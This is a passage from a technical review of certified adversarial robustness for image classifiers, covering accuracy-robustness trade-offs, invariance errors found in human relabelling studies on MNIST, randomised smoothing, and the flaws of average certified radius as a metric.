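Some loss of clean accuracy might be unavoidable for any robust network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple model of the data to prove that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

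With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless by itself. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of that average from 0.03 to −0.03 for an input labelled +1, and this classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

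No classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so if it is right about the first, it is wrong about the second. The bound has a factor of 19 because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong (95% against 5%).

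More training data can't remove this conflict, because it is a property of the distribution. Slack in the bounds doesn't contribute to it either, because both classifiers are linear and IBP is exact for a single linear layer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that in real image datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart that perturbation balls of the usual size don't overlap. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, with output that changes only slowly near each image. They attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that fail to enforce this smoothness or that generalise poorly.

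Separation within a dataset is limited evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Samples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also be well separated, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on fresh inputs from that model. Two inputs from opposite classes almost certainly differ by several units in at least one of the model's 10,000 weak features, and two perturbations of 0.06 can close a gap of only 0.12.

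A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of problems in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so a linear classifier easily reaches 100% clean accuracy. But a small perturbation can flip that sign. The other coordinates place the input at a corner of a hypercube, and an arbitrary rule assigns each corner a label. A classifier that applies this rule is perfectly robust, but learning the rule would take examples from most of the corners, and a 30-dimensional hypercube has about a billion corners.

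Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy in practice, even though it uses no sound bound. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy. Some of the loss under certified training may therefore be unrelated to the bound, but a general conflict between accuracy and robustness can't explain all of it, because MTL-IBP beats IBP on both measures at 2/255.

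The six certified methods in *CTBENCH* also fail to certify many of the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 5,206 are not certified for any of the six networks at 8/255. If the failures were independent, we would expect 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. All six methods rely on IBP, though, so the overlap could also come from the bound they share.

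On MNIST, certified training reduces clean accuracy and true robustness only slightly. At ε = 0.1, TAPS has a clean accuracy of 99.16%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. Its certified accuracy is 98.52%, and attacks show that the PGD network's robust accuracy is at most 98.97%, so certified training loses at most 0.45 points of true robustness compared with PGD.

At ε = 0.3, the TAPS network is provably more robust than the PGD network on this test set, because its certified accuracy of 93.95% exceeds the PGD network's accuracy under attack, 93.83%. The margin is only 12 images, about as large as the variation between random seeds, and EDAC's upper limit on robust accuracy is higher, at 95.02%. Clean accuracy falls by just under one point. Mao and colleagues attribute the small loss at ε = 0.1 to the network having enough capacity for the task. This fits the earlier finding that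 certified training restricts what a network can compute, since an easy task leaves spare capacity.

### Corrupted images

Robustness inside a small ball could also help or harm a network's accuracy on images outside the ball. Mao and colleagues tested this with MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, versions of the two datasets with corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. They report each network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy.

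On MNIST-C, certified training often raised this ratio well above that of ordinary training, but sharply lowered it for some of the 15 corruptions. Both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. Certified training did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines, and worse on digits with an added stripe. On CIFAR-10-C, both kinds of training helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but left networks less resilient than ordinary ones to changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues attribute this to distance, since training protects the immediate surroundings of each image and a global change in brightness moves the image far outside them.

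A network with a higher ratio can still classify fewer corrupted images correctly. The IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 48.51%, so even if corruption did it no harm, an ordinary network would get more corrupted images right as long as it kept more than 53% of its own clean accuracy. This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the clean accuracies are within about one point of each other. On MNIST, a network's rank by certified accuracy was a poor guide to its rank on corrupted images, and the training radius made little difference for most corruptions.

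## Certificates that cover the wrong inputs

Most corrupted images lie outside the perturbation ball, where the certificate does not apply. The specification can also be wrong inside the ball, because it requires the same label for every image there. If a person would label one of those images differently, a valid certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies it.

Researchers use balls because they have no good description of the inputs they care about. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) gives this reason for checking only small balls around test images, and assumes that inputs close to a valid one are also reasonable. Robustness research usually also assumes that no change within the ball alters the right answer, an assumption that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls subtle.

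### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, compare networks with a labelling oracle, an imaginary judge that gives every input its true label, or no label if the input is unrecognisable. For handwritten digits, human readers take the oracle's place. Suppose a network classifies x correctly, and x* lies within ε of x. Then x* is

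- a sensitivity adversarial example if the network's answer changes;
- an invariance adversarial example if the true label changes to another class but the network's answer stays the same.

Certified accuracy and attack accuracy take only sensitivity into account. Whether invariance examples can exist within a given radius depends on the smallest label-changing perturbation:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which the oracle assigns x + Δ to another class

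Here ‖Δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. If ε is below ε*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains no image of another class. If ε is larger, any network with a certificate for x must misclassify the nearest image of another class.

There may be no good choice of ε. Suppose the input is two numbers instead of an image, and the true label is the sign of the first number. For x = (0.3, 0), lowering the first number by more than 0.3 changes the label. A certificate with ε = 0.2 covers only inputs with the same true label as x, but it leaves out (0.3, 1), which also has that label. A certificate with ε = 1 covers that point, but it also guarantees that the network gives (−0.1, 0) the same answer as x, even though their true labels differ.

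Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that, in the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. They also show that sensitivity errors, where the answer changes but the true class doesn't, can affect different inputs from invariance errors, where the true class changes but the answer doesn't. Their classifier has to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, but it ignores ten of the dimensions. Moving a point along the outer sphere into the ignored dimensions can make the classifier label it as inner, which is a sensitivity error. Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ignored dimensions leaves its label unchanged, which is an invariance error. Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere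 and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so testing with only one kind of attack would miss the errors on one of the spheres.

### A distance that matches human judgement

In the two-number example, a distance that ignored the second number would solve the problem. For images of digits, a similar solution would be a distance under which every image of a 3 is closer to every other image of a 3 than to any image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

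The proof uses the distance to build a classifier that stores one correctly labelled example of each class and gives every new input the label of the nearest stored example. A new 3 is always closer to the stored 3 than to the stored 5, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a suitable distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

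Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about specifications in general in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, arguing that writing a proper one for the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task directly.

The lemma concerns a distance that is correct for every pair of inputs, but a certificate only needs a region around each image that contains no images of another class. A small enough ball meets this requirement but does not cover many harmless changes.

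### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether standard perturbation balls contain images of other classes. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations.

For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched the training images of particular other digits (for a 1, it tried 7s and 4s), including slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized versions. It chose the closest match and moved every pixel of the original towards it, by at most ε. The program didn't use a network. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of labellers gave it the same new label.

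| Images | ε | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| Made by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| Made by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The readers were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits. The difference between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed most of the label changes possible at ε = 0.4. A variant of the attack, which limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, succeeded on 55% of the digits and changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

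The main test used a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images for that radius, the network gave the original label 96 times, but its labels matched the human readers' labels 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the images made by hand, they matched 12% of the time.

These two percentages depend mostly on how often the alterations changed the label people chose. A network that ignored every alteration would score about the same, because people kept the original label on roughly 63% and 12% of the images. The images that people relabelled are more informative. The certified network departed from the original label on only four automated images, so it agreed with people on at most four of the 37 they relabelled, or 11%. An undefended network agreed with them on 51%. The networks' different architectures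 are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Much of the result also follows from the certificates alone. If 88% of digits can be altered within the ball so that people read them differently, and 87% of digits are certified, then at least 75% must meet both conditions. For each of these, the network's error on the altered image can be proved without running the network on it.

No one appears to have repeated the human study on newer certified networks, but the same arithmetic applies to them because Melis and colleagues still used ε = 0.3 for MNIST in 2026. The TAPS network from the previous section has a certified accuracy of 93.95% at that radius. If 21% of digits have a relabelled version within 0.3, then at least about 15% of digits have a certificate that covers an error. This estimate is rough because the 21% comes from a sample of only 100 digits. Raising a network's certified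 accuracy increases the minimum share of these errors.

### Whether training makes it worse

A mistaken specification produces a Goodhart effect only if training on it makes the network worse. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks with a radius ε from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. Even those trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

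Training also caused harmful invariance beyond the training ball, without providing much robustness there. A network trained at ε = 0.2 has little resistance to attacks at 0.3, but it did worse than an undefended network on relabelled images at 0.3 and above.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports a change in the same direction in a separate experiment. The MNIST network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of 100 digits altered by hand, and on 57.9% after adversarial training at ε = 0.3. Neither series involved certified training, so the evidence that certified training has this effect comes mainly from the single CROWN-IBP network.

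### Features that are too robust

It is surprising that such networks do so well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each input has a true label z, either +1 or −1. The first feature is z/2, and its sign defines the true label. The second feature is +1 or −1 and matches z only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. (The model also has many weak, noisy features, which make an ordinary classifier too sensitive.)

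Datasets are usually cleaner than real-world data. Suppose that in the cleaned data the second feature matches z 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is then right on 99% of the data, and no change below 1 can flip its answer, so it would get a certificate at ε = 0.99 for every input. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature flips the true label, so an attacker who stays within that radius can make the classifier wrong on every input.

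Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a feature of this kind in MNIST. It presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, yet it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, and changes of 0.4 per pixel barely affect it. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a related example in which a classifier first rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes nearly all small perturbations, but also faint grey strokes that make a 1 look like a 4 to a person.

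Test accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the test images were tidied in the same way as the training images. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an endless supply of them might not include the altered ones. This also limits the argument that Yang and colleagues base on the separation between classes in real datasets, because the altered digits lie between the classes and people can still read them.

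### Data augmentation and training on altered images

The model suggests data augmentation as a remedy. If we know that a feature is irrelevant, we can vary it at random during training so that the network can't rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting each training digit slightly before running the attack on it.

Networks trained in this way agreed with people more often on the relabelled images. They also became harder to make robust at large ε, which is desirable here because robustness at those radii requires wrong answers. But those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network. Augmentation helps only with the irrelevant features that someone has thought of. These experiments also used adversarial rather than certified training.

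Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct approach, adding 500 altered digits to the training data. They trained the network on these and on ordinary attacks at the same time. Compared with adversarial training alone, this lowered the share of attacks the network resisted from 88.9% to 79.0%, but raised its agreement with people on digits altered by hand from 57.9% to 71.0%.

Ten participants labelled all 500 altered digits, because the algorithm that generated the digits labelled them unreliably. Retraining an ordinary network on the algorithm's labels reduced its clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%. The need for human labels limits the method to tasks for which people can label enough altered images. The results also fluctuated during training, and no one has shown that the method works together with certificates.

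### Choosing the radius and the norm

The most common reply is that perturbation balls should be small enough that the label doesn't change within them. The radii used for colour photographs mostly meet this condition, although 8/255 is borderline.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that attacks at that radius fooled their best adversarially trained network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then tried to classify the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges got it right, or if one human did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. Assuming people would correctly classify every altered image that did not fool the network, average human accuracy on all 10,000 altered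 images would be 90.46%.

Most of the invalid images no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of them, about 3% of the test set, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. The benchmark counted the network's change of answer as an error, and a certificate at this radius would have ruled out that change.

Existing certificates at 8/255 may still not cover any errors. The networks in the previous section have certified accuracies of about 35% at this radius, so the invalid images could all belong to the uncertified majority. But on MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy is so high that the certified and invalid images must overlap. Bartoldson and colleagues also had only three human judges, all from their own team, and they looked only at images that fooled one network. Other images may have a label-changing perturbation that the attack on that network didn't find.

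The other reported label changes on photographs involve larger perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues cite examples at 16/255 on the large photographic dataset ImageNet, and at 25/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 2/255 therefore seems safe. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people are poor at noticing small perturbations but much better at noticing those of 8/255. A change that people can't see is unlikely to alter how they label a picture, though they may also keep the same label after noticing a change.

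A small radius doesn't fully solve the problem, since training at small radii already made the MNIST networks less sensitive to meaningful changes outside the ball. A single radius for the whole dataset is also a compromise, because ε* differs between images. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because a ball of that size could contain every other image in one dataset and none in another.

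Changing the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation, doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) as adding barely visible noise. A Euclidean ball around the original picture therefore contains both altered pictures or neither.

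Certificates also carry over poorly from one norm to another. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for how much protection carries over. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.5 protects against simultaneous changes to all of them only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255 each. A user who expects attacks measured in a different norm can therefore get much less protection than the certified radius suggests.

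### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate proves that the network's predicted label is constant over the ball, but that label can still be wrong. Researchers who report certified accuracy check the predicted label against the test data, so a certified wrong answer doesn't count, but nobody has the true labels for this check once a network is in use.

A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance from an input to the nearest change of label. Cullen and colleagues therefore object to describing it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the input is already adversarial, the nearest change may restore the correct label. They also give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label and so certifies everything.

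*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that natural-looking altered images can be misclassified and still carry strong certificates, both for networks trained with CROWN-IBP and for randomised smoothing. The altered images lie outside the certified balls of the originals, so the certificates remain correct as stated.

A certificate gives users reliable information if they know that any attacker could have changed each pixel by at most ε. When the image they receive is certified for changes of that size, the unaltered image lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. The answer may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that only the absence of a certificate currently gives users reliable information to act on. They accept the guarantee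 for attackers who are known to respect the limit, but they worry that, in practice, attackers may not respect it and that users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

Tramèr and colleagues also accept that the proof for the CROWN-IBP network is mathematically correct. But the proved statement does not imply that the network classifies 87% of digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4.

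### Richer specifications

One alternative to the ball is a model of realistic variation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes generators that take an image and a setting, such as the amount of snow, and produce a new version of the scene. The specification then requires the same answer at every setting, which covers large, natural changes that a ball leaves out. But it still assumes that the generator never changes the true label, so whether it covers the right inputs depends on the quality of the generator rather than the choice of radius.

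Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a generator and randomised smoothing to certify classifiers against small shifts in the generator's internal description of an image and against changes to named attributes (by default, 15 for a dataset of 200 bird species). For the attributes, a certificate gives the number that can flip before the classifier's answer might change.

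The question of invariance arises again here, because flipping enough attributes can turn one species of bird into another. A large certified radius may then mean that the classifier ignores features that define the species. The experiments can't detect this, because the reference label for a generated image is whatever two classifiers agree on, not a human judgement. Zhang and colleagues claim no guarantee beyond the changes their generator can produce.

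Geng and colleagues specify inputs by their activation patterns rather than describing them directly. For each class, they look for a set of neurons that are on and another set that are off for most training images. A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns that class to every input with this pattern. On MNIST, the verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. Certified balls around the training images covered no test images, because the test images lie too far from the training images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which continues this line of work, notes that nearly all verification research still relies on balls around reference images.

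The wider coverage has its own weakness because the patterns come from the network under test. If the network wrongly treats two kinds of image alike, they can share a pattern, and the proof will cover both. The loosest pattern for the digit 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also 20 other digits. Stricter patterns match fewer wrong digits but also fewer right ones. One stricter pattern matched 775 of the zeros and one other digit.

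No one has put the generators or the activation patterns through a test like the one with 40 human readers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an input that leave a network's answer the same, and still describes as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to these large ones.

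## Average certified radius and the inputs it neglects

An average over the test set can be misleading even when every certificate is valid and covers the right inputs. The best-documented example is average certified radius, a common score for classifiers certified by randomised smoothing.

### How randomised smoothing certifies a radius

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier on top of an existing one. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the existing classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within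 a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. For scale, a change of size 1 could alter 100 pixel values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by eight steps each.

The formula comes from considering the least robust classifier consistent with p. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The majority label's share of the copies falls fastest if a flat boundary, perpendicular to the movement, separates that label from all others. That share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

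Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the majority label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence limit on p, which goes into the formula. For each image, the chance that the radius is too large is at most α = 0.1%. If the limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all n new copies get the majority label, the limit is only α^(1/n), so with 100,000 copies the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

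The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their predictions. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that had proved feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs, although certifying each one took 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows larger radii but obscures the image, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

### A single number for a whole curve

Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy at a range of radii, which gives a falling curve for each network. Two such curves often cross, and then neither network is simply better. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, therefore added a single score, average certified radius (ACR):

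ACR = average over the test set of R(x), with R(x) = 0 if the label is wrong

An image on which the procedure abstains also counts as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

ACR is a reasonable measure for users who are equally likely to face attacks of every strength between zero and the largest certifiable radius, because ACR divided by that radius is then the expected certified accuracy. Few users face attacks like that, and a network that most of them would reject can have the higher ACR. On CIFAR-10, the MACER network with σ = 0.25 has an ACR of 0.556 and classifies 81% of unmodified images correctly. With σ = 1, its ACR rises to 0.792, but it classifies only 45% correctly.

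MACER is also a training method that targets the certified radius directly. It adds a penalty term to the ordinary loss. The penalty shrinks as the radius grows and applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right. Increasing the penalty's weight raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered clean accuracy. Because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near p = 1, Zhai and colleagues had to switch the penalty off above a certain radius to keep the gradients from exploding. They set this cut-off at 4σ, which is larger than any radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, so training could still work to increase the radii of images that were already very robust.

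### A high score for a constant classifier

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any ACR, however high. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test images. If the classifier always answers with that class, all noisy copies agree, so with N copies per image

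ACR ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases.

The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of copies, however. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image, it is only 0.38, lower than that of every properly trained network that Sun and colleagues compared. Reaching 0.844, the highest value they report for that noise level, would take more than 10¹⁷ copies per image. The theorem therefore shows a problem with what ACR measures, but inflating the score this way is impractical.

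Average certified radius (ACR) is a valid lower bound on the average true robust radius, but that average is itself a poor goal. A constant classifier has an infinite true radius on every image it classifies correctly, and sampling more noisy copies of an image only brings the certified radius closer to the true one, so the problem doesn't come from slack in the bound.

With fewer classes, the problem appears at realistic numbers of copies. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always gives the same label, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with p = 0.9.

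| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, classifier with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. With 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28. The certified accuracy curves clearly show that at a radius of 1, the useful classifier is certified on every image and the constant one on half.

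### Where a gain in p counts most

Below, p is the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of an image correctly. It is low for images that the classifier gets wrong, which Sun and colleagues call hard, and close to 1 for easy ones.

With 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. For an image that the classifier always gets wrong, p would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 to gain as much, and the rise from 0 to 0.5 would add nothing to ACR. The radius grows by about 2.5σ per unit of p just above p = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99, and about 300σ at 0.999.

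Easy images are not necessarily the easiest to improve, because a gain from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the network to eliminate nine tenths of its remaining errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the question as empirical.

### What the newer training methods gave up

The simplest way to train a classifier for smoothing is Gaussian training, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Later methods add loss terms or adversarial attacks and achieve higher ACR. The table shows results from Sun and colleagues for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

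| Training method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.75 | Gradient ratio, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 16.0% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 20.5% | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.28 |

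SmoothAdv trains on attacked images, Consistency penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image, and SmoothMix trains on blends of clean and attacked images. CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images.

All four have lower clean accuracy than Gaussian training. The distributions of p show that the newer methods leave more images with p near 0, where the accuracy is lost, as well as more with p near 1. The same pattern appears at the other noise levels and on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

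The last column gives the ratio of the average gradient size for easy images to that for hard ones, which measures their relative influence on the network's weights. The ratio is less than 0.5 under Gaussian training and more than 4 under CAT-RS. It is only a rough guide to ACR, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than Consistency but a lower ACR.

Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 at four leading conferences to see how much ACR mattered to the field. Ten papers used customised models and claimed the best results to date. Seven relied on ACR alone for that claim, since their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

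This evidence establishes the trade-off more firmly than its cause. SmoothAdv shows the same pattern but dates from 2019, before ACR came into use, so the metric can't have caused the pattern there. ACR may instead have influenced which later ideas researchers kept and published. Any of the newer methods is still a better choice for anyone who needs a radius of 0.5 or more, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made real progress at large radii.

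### Training without the hard images

If neglecting hard images raises ACR, deliberately discarding them should raise it too. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training. After 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, they permanently removed every training image on which p was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. They then used the remaining images with larger estimated certified radii more often in training. Finally, they replaced the purely random noise with noise of the same overall size, chosen to make the network misclassify the image, so that even very easy images remained useful for training.

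| σ | Training images kept | ACR, CAT-RS | ACR, three changes | Clean accuracy, Gaussian | Clean accuracy, three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.562 | 0.564 | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.757 | 0.760 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.815 | 0.844 | 51.5% | 42.0% |

CAT-RS had the highest ACR of the earlier methods at every noise level. The modified training beat it each time, even after discarding up to 42% of the training images. Averaged over three runs, the modified training's ACR was 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843 at the three noise levels, and its lead was clear only at σ = 1. On ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training.

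At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes gave a clean accuracy of 68.4%, almost the same as Gaussian training, and raised certified accuracy at every nonzero radius tested. Searching for harder noise, when used alone, lowered clean accuracy to 63.4%. Adding discarding to the other two changes raised clean accuracy from 56.1% to 59.3%. The network probably couldn't have learned most of the discarded images at this noise level, and training on them held back its performance on others. At σ = 1, however, discarding lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

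The experiment therefore shows that a network can reach a record ACR without being trained for robustness on all the data, but it doesn't show that leaving out hard images always harms the network.

### Classes that shrink under noise

The neglected inputs can be concentrated in particular classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothing can shrink the region a classifier assigns to a class. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the original classifier assigns class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier assigns class A only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, the limits are about −0.48 and 0.48. Above σ = 1.48, class A disappears, because even at the centre most noisy copies land outside its original region.

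To measure the effect on real images, Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed the classifiers with the same amount of noise.

| σ | ACR | Average radius, correct images only | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
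| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The classifiers with σ = 3 almost never recognise their worst class, yet they have a higher ACR than those with σ = 0.12. From σ = 0.5 to σ = 1, accuracy on the worst class halves while ACR barely changes. In one comparison at σ = 1, the classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. Averaging the radius over only the correctly classified images is even more misleading, because that average keeps rising as accuracy falls sharply.

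These classifiers were trained only with Gaussian noise, not optimised for ACR. The imbalance comes from smoothing and from training on noise, and ACR doesn't measure it. Training on noisy images usually helps a smoothed classifier, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that it doesn't always remove the imbalance. For some artificial two-class distributions, the training noise itself makes the classifier favour one class.

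### Reporting the whole distribution

Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using ACR and report the whole distribution of p over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 copies of each. Readers can use this distribution to calculate the expected certified accuracy for any radius and any number of copies. For example, suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image. With σ = 1 and 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.81. For the network trained with the three changes, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images meet that requirement, and this percentage is its expected certified accuracy.

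A general conversion factor couldn't replace this calculation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that using fewer copies lowers accuracy at a given radius by an amount that depends on the distribution of p, which differs between models and datasets.

At a fixed noise level, the distribution contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, because the radius depends only on p. Readers could therefore have seen the loss on hard images in the tables of many earlier papers, and a more detailed report helps only if people look beyond the headline number.

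Comparing distributions of p also often doesn't identify a best network. Sun and colleagues call one network better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has more images with p above that threshold. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by this standard. But Gaussian training is best at thresholds up to about 0.65, while the network with the highest ACR is worst at thresholds below 0.75. ACR was introduced to provide a single ranking.

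The distribution also doesn't show which images are neglected. Two classifiers could have the same distribution though one fails equally often in every class and the other fails mainly on cats. Detecting that difference requires separate results for each class, such as those Mohapatra and colleagues measured.

In addition, p alone doesn't always determine the best available certificate. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use a version of the formula that includes q, the probability of the second most likely label:

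R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.51σ, but the formula based on p alone gives no certificate. So some images that count as hard under the simpler formula may be certifiable.

When the number of copies is fixed, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. This avoids favouring large radii, but the figures can come from different networks, and there may be no single network that achieves them all. Choosing the noise level from test results is also a form of tuning on the test set, which happens in IBP-based work too.

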